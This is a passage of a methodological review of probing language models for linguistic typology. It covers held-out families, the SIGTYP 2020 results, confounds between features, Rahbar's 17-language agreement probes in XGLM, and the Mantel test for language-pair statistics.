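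Malaviya and colleagues included family and location in their baseline, and Bjerva and Augenstein held out the largest family for each feature, but neither study excluded all related and neighbouring languages. Östling and Kurfalı say they haven't established exactly why their results differ from the earlier ones. Relatedness is the most likely reason, given the word-list results, but the studies also differ in their features and probes.

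Even the strict test needs a high threshold. In two cases, the word-list vectors scored slightly above 99% of the probes trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling labels destroys every pattern among the languages, including any that remain by accident after the exclusions, so it sets the baseline too low. The clear successes in the table are well above this baseline, but a score of 0.6 would be weak evidence.

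A family tree built from a model's vectors, such as the Indo-European tree of Rakshit and colleagues, can't replace this kind of test. Östling and Kurfalı point out that overall similarity doesn't show how a language differs from its relatives, or anything about the grammar of a language without relatives, such as Basque.

### Six held-out groups

*SIGTYP 2020 Shared Task* (2020) describes a competition with a similar safeguard. Five teams predicted missing entries in the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of typological features. The organisers held out six genera, which are groups of fairly closely related languages: Mayan, Tucanoan, Madang, Mahakiranti, Northern Pama-Nyungan and Nilotic. They removed all languages in these genera from the training data, along with every language within 1,000 km of them, which left 1,250 languages. A genus is smaller than a family, so more distant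 relatives could remain in training if they were spoken more than 1,000 km away.

The systems worked mainly from the database, family trees and maps instead of a language model's embeddings. Their results show how well a system can do without any text in the language. The table gives accuracy for two systems and the organisers' two baselines, with each held-out genus counting equally.

| Method | Six held-out genera | Other genera |
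|---|---|---|
| Best system, from Charles University | 75% | 76% |
| Family trees reconstructed from word lists | 66% | 65% |
| Most frequent value in the training data | 48% | 53% |
| Value from the language with the nearest vector | 47% | 51% |

The last row uses language vectors from an older character model, one of those that Östling and Kurfalı later tested. The method fills in each missing feature by copying the value from the nearest language for which it is known. In four of the six held-out genera, this did worse than always choosing the most frequent value. Removing relatives can't be the whole explanation, because the method also did slightly worse on languages from other genera, whose relatives were mostly available. Copying from a single nearest neighbour is a crude way to use the vectors, but the result adds to the doubts about them.

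The best system lost almost no accuracy on the held-out genera. It was given some of each test language's features and used correlations between features to predict the rest. For example, languages that put the object before the verb usually have postpositions. The stronger systems also lost more accuracy when the organisers hid a larger share of a language's features. So a method can predict word order accurately for an unfamiliar group of languages without any direct evidence about word order, as long as it has other information about their grammar.

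### What remains after holding out a family

A probe can exploit the same correlations. Probes of Östling and Kurfalı's models for changing word forms scored about 0.7 on the order of object and verb, although the models had never seen a sentence. The probes had learned to detect prefixes and suffixes, which correlate with word order. For the noun model, the probe's answers matched affix position better than object-verb order, by 0.19 in F1. Similarly, a probe trained on the order of relative clauses predicted adpositions (0.88) much better than relative clauses (0.65).

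These probes had passed every test of independence from family and region. Östling and Kurfalı found the problem by comparing each probe's answers with every other feature they had data for. Languages that break the usual pattern would be especially informative. Persian, for example, normally puts the verb last but uses prepositions, so a probe that relies on adpositions should get Persian's verb order wrong.

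Family is also an imperfect guide to how similar two grammars are. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) compared the 2,467 languages in Grambank, a database of grammatical features. For 32% of them, the language with the most similar feature values belonged to another family. Within most of the 25 largest families, pairs of languages agreed on fewer than 60% of feature values on average. Holding out a family therefore often leaves a language with very similar grammar in the training data, and choosing one language per family doesn't guarantee a diverse sample.

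The 32% includes languages from very small families and languages with no known relatives, whose closest match must lie in another family. The figure isn't a reason to stop holding out families, because a probe needs unrelated languages with the same feature value to learn from. But if those languages resemble the test language in dozens of other ways, the probe's success on one feature is weak evidence that the model represents that feature in particular.

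### Seventeen languages and a probe that sometimes fails

Typological distance can also mislead if a probe works better in some languages than in others. Rahbar examined this in a study of subject–verb agreement that accompanies the brain experiment. The study used XGLM-1.7B and sentence pairs in 17 languages. The two sentences in each pair were identical except that one had a wrong verb form. For each language, Rahbar trained a linear probe to recognise the correct sentence from the model's middle layer at the position of the verb, then applied it to each of the other 16, giving 272 combinations of source and target language.

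Accuracy fell as the syntactic distance between the two languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66. This is what we'd expect if similar languages share a representation of agreement. But the probes for Hindi (37.5%), Urdu (43.3%), Turkish (49.3%) and Arabic (49.7%) did no better than guessing in their own language. If a probe doesn't work in Hindi, we can't use it to tell whether Hindi shares anything with French. These four languages are also among the five most distant from the rest of the sample. Across all 17 languages, a probe's accuracy in its own language correlated at −0.74 with that language's average distance from the others.

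The cause of the failures is unknown. The amount of probe training data is an unlikely cause, because sixteen of the probes trained on exactly 180 pairs, and Basque reached 75.5% with only 163. Rahbar suggests the amount of text in XGLM's own training, the way the tokeniser cuts long words, or a real difference in how the model represents agreement. Script is another possible cause, because Hindi, Urdu and Arabic are the only languages in the sample that don't use the Latin, Cyrillic or Greek alphabet. Hindi's score is also too low to be easily explained by chance with about 120 test items, so there may be a systematic problem in the data or the probe.

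A control task wouldn't reveal this problem. As Rahbar notes, a probe can be selective in every language and still be much more reliable in some than in others.

### Why the share of artefact is unknown

Leaving out the four languages weakened the correlation from −0.66 to −0.47, so distance explained 22% of the variation in transfer instead of 43%. The same step also removed most of the largest distances, and correlations usually shrink when the range of a variable narrows, even if every measurement is sound. The drop therefore doesn't show that half of the effect came from broken probes.

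To separate the two explanations, Rahbar tried all 2,380 ways of leaving out four languages. Only two weakened the correlation more than leaving out the failed four, but this isn't strong evidence against the probes, because most of the other choices removed languages near the centre of the sample and hardly narrowed the range. Only three narrowed it at least as much as leaving out the failed four did, and these gave correlations of −0.33, −0.46 and −0.48. The result for the failed four is in line with them, so a narrower range alone might explain the whole drop. Three comparisons are too few to establish that or to rule out a large contribution from the probes.

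The estimate for the remaining 13 languages is also very uncertain. When Rahbar resampled the languages, the 95% interval ran from −0.77 to +0.18. More sentences in the same languages wouldn't help much unless they fixed the failed probes. The sample needs languages with working probes that are distant from the others, and so far Basque is the only clear case.

### Counting languages instead of pairs

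The 272 combinations are not independent observations, because each language appears in 32 of them, 16 times as the source and 16 as the target. If something about Turkish makes its results unusual, it will affect all 32 of its combinations. A significance test that treats the 272 combinations as independent will then give p-values that are far too small.

The Mantel test, which N. Mantel introduced in 1967 for detecting clusters of disease, avoids this by shuffling languages instead of pairs:

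1. Put the distances between the languages in one table and the results in another, with a row and a column for each language.
2. Compute the correlation between matching cells.
3. Randomly reassign the language names in one table, moving each language's row and column together. Turkish results might now face Finnish distances.
4. Recompute the correlation, and repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

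Every shuffle in the Mantel test keeps whatever is unusual about Turkish together, so the test takes it into account. With four languages, there are 12 ordered pairs, which can be arranged in about 479 million ways, but only 24 ways to assign the four names. A test that shuffles pairs could therefore produce a tiny p-value, while the Mantel test can't go below 1/24, or about 0.04.

The fall in probe transfer with distance passes the Mantel test, since none of 10,000 shuffles of the languages matched the observed correlation (p = 0.0001). Rahbar also tested steering, by adding the direction found by one language's probe to the model's vectors while it read another language. For each of the 17 source languages, this made the model favour correct sentences more strongly, on average, than adding random directions did. The advantage also seemed to shrink with distance, with a correlation of −0.22.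 This trend looks clear if each language pair is counted as a separate observation (p = 0.0006), but it doesn't pass the Mantel test (p = 0.155).

Random directions tended to have more effect on typologically distant languages, although this trend was also uncertain once Rahbar shuffled languages (p = 0.081). A researcher who doesn't subtract this effect could mistake a general sensitivity to disturbance for something specific to grammar.

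The Mantel test still assumes that the languages are interchangeable. Rahbar acknowledges that this isn't quite true of Hindi and Urdu, or of the Romance languages, which resemble each other for historical reasons. Twelve of the 17 languages are Indo-European, including five Romance languages, and the remaining five come from only four families, so even 17 overstates the number of independent cases.
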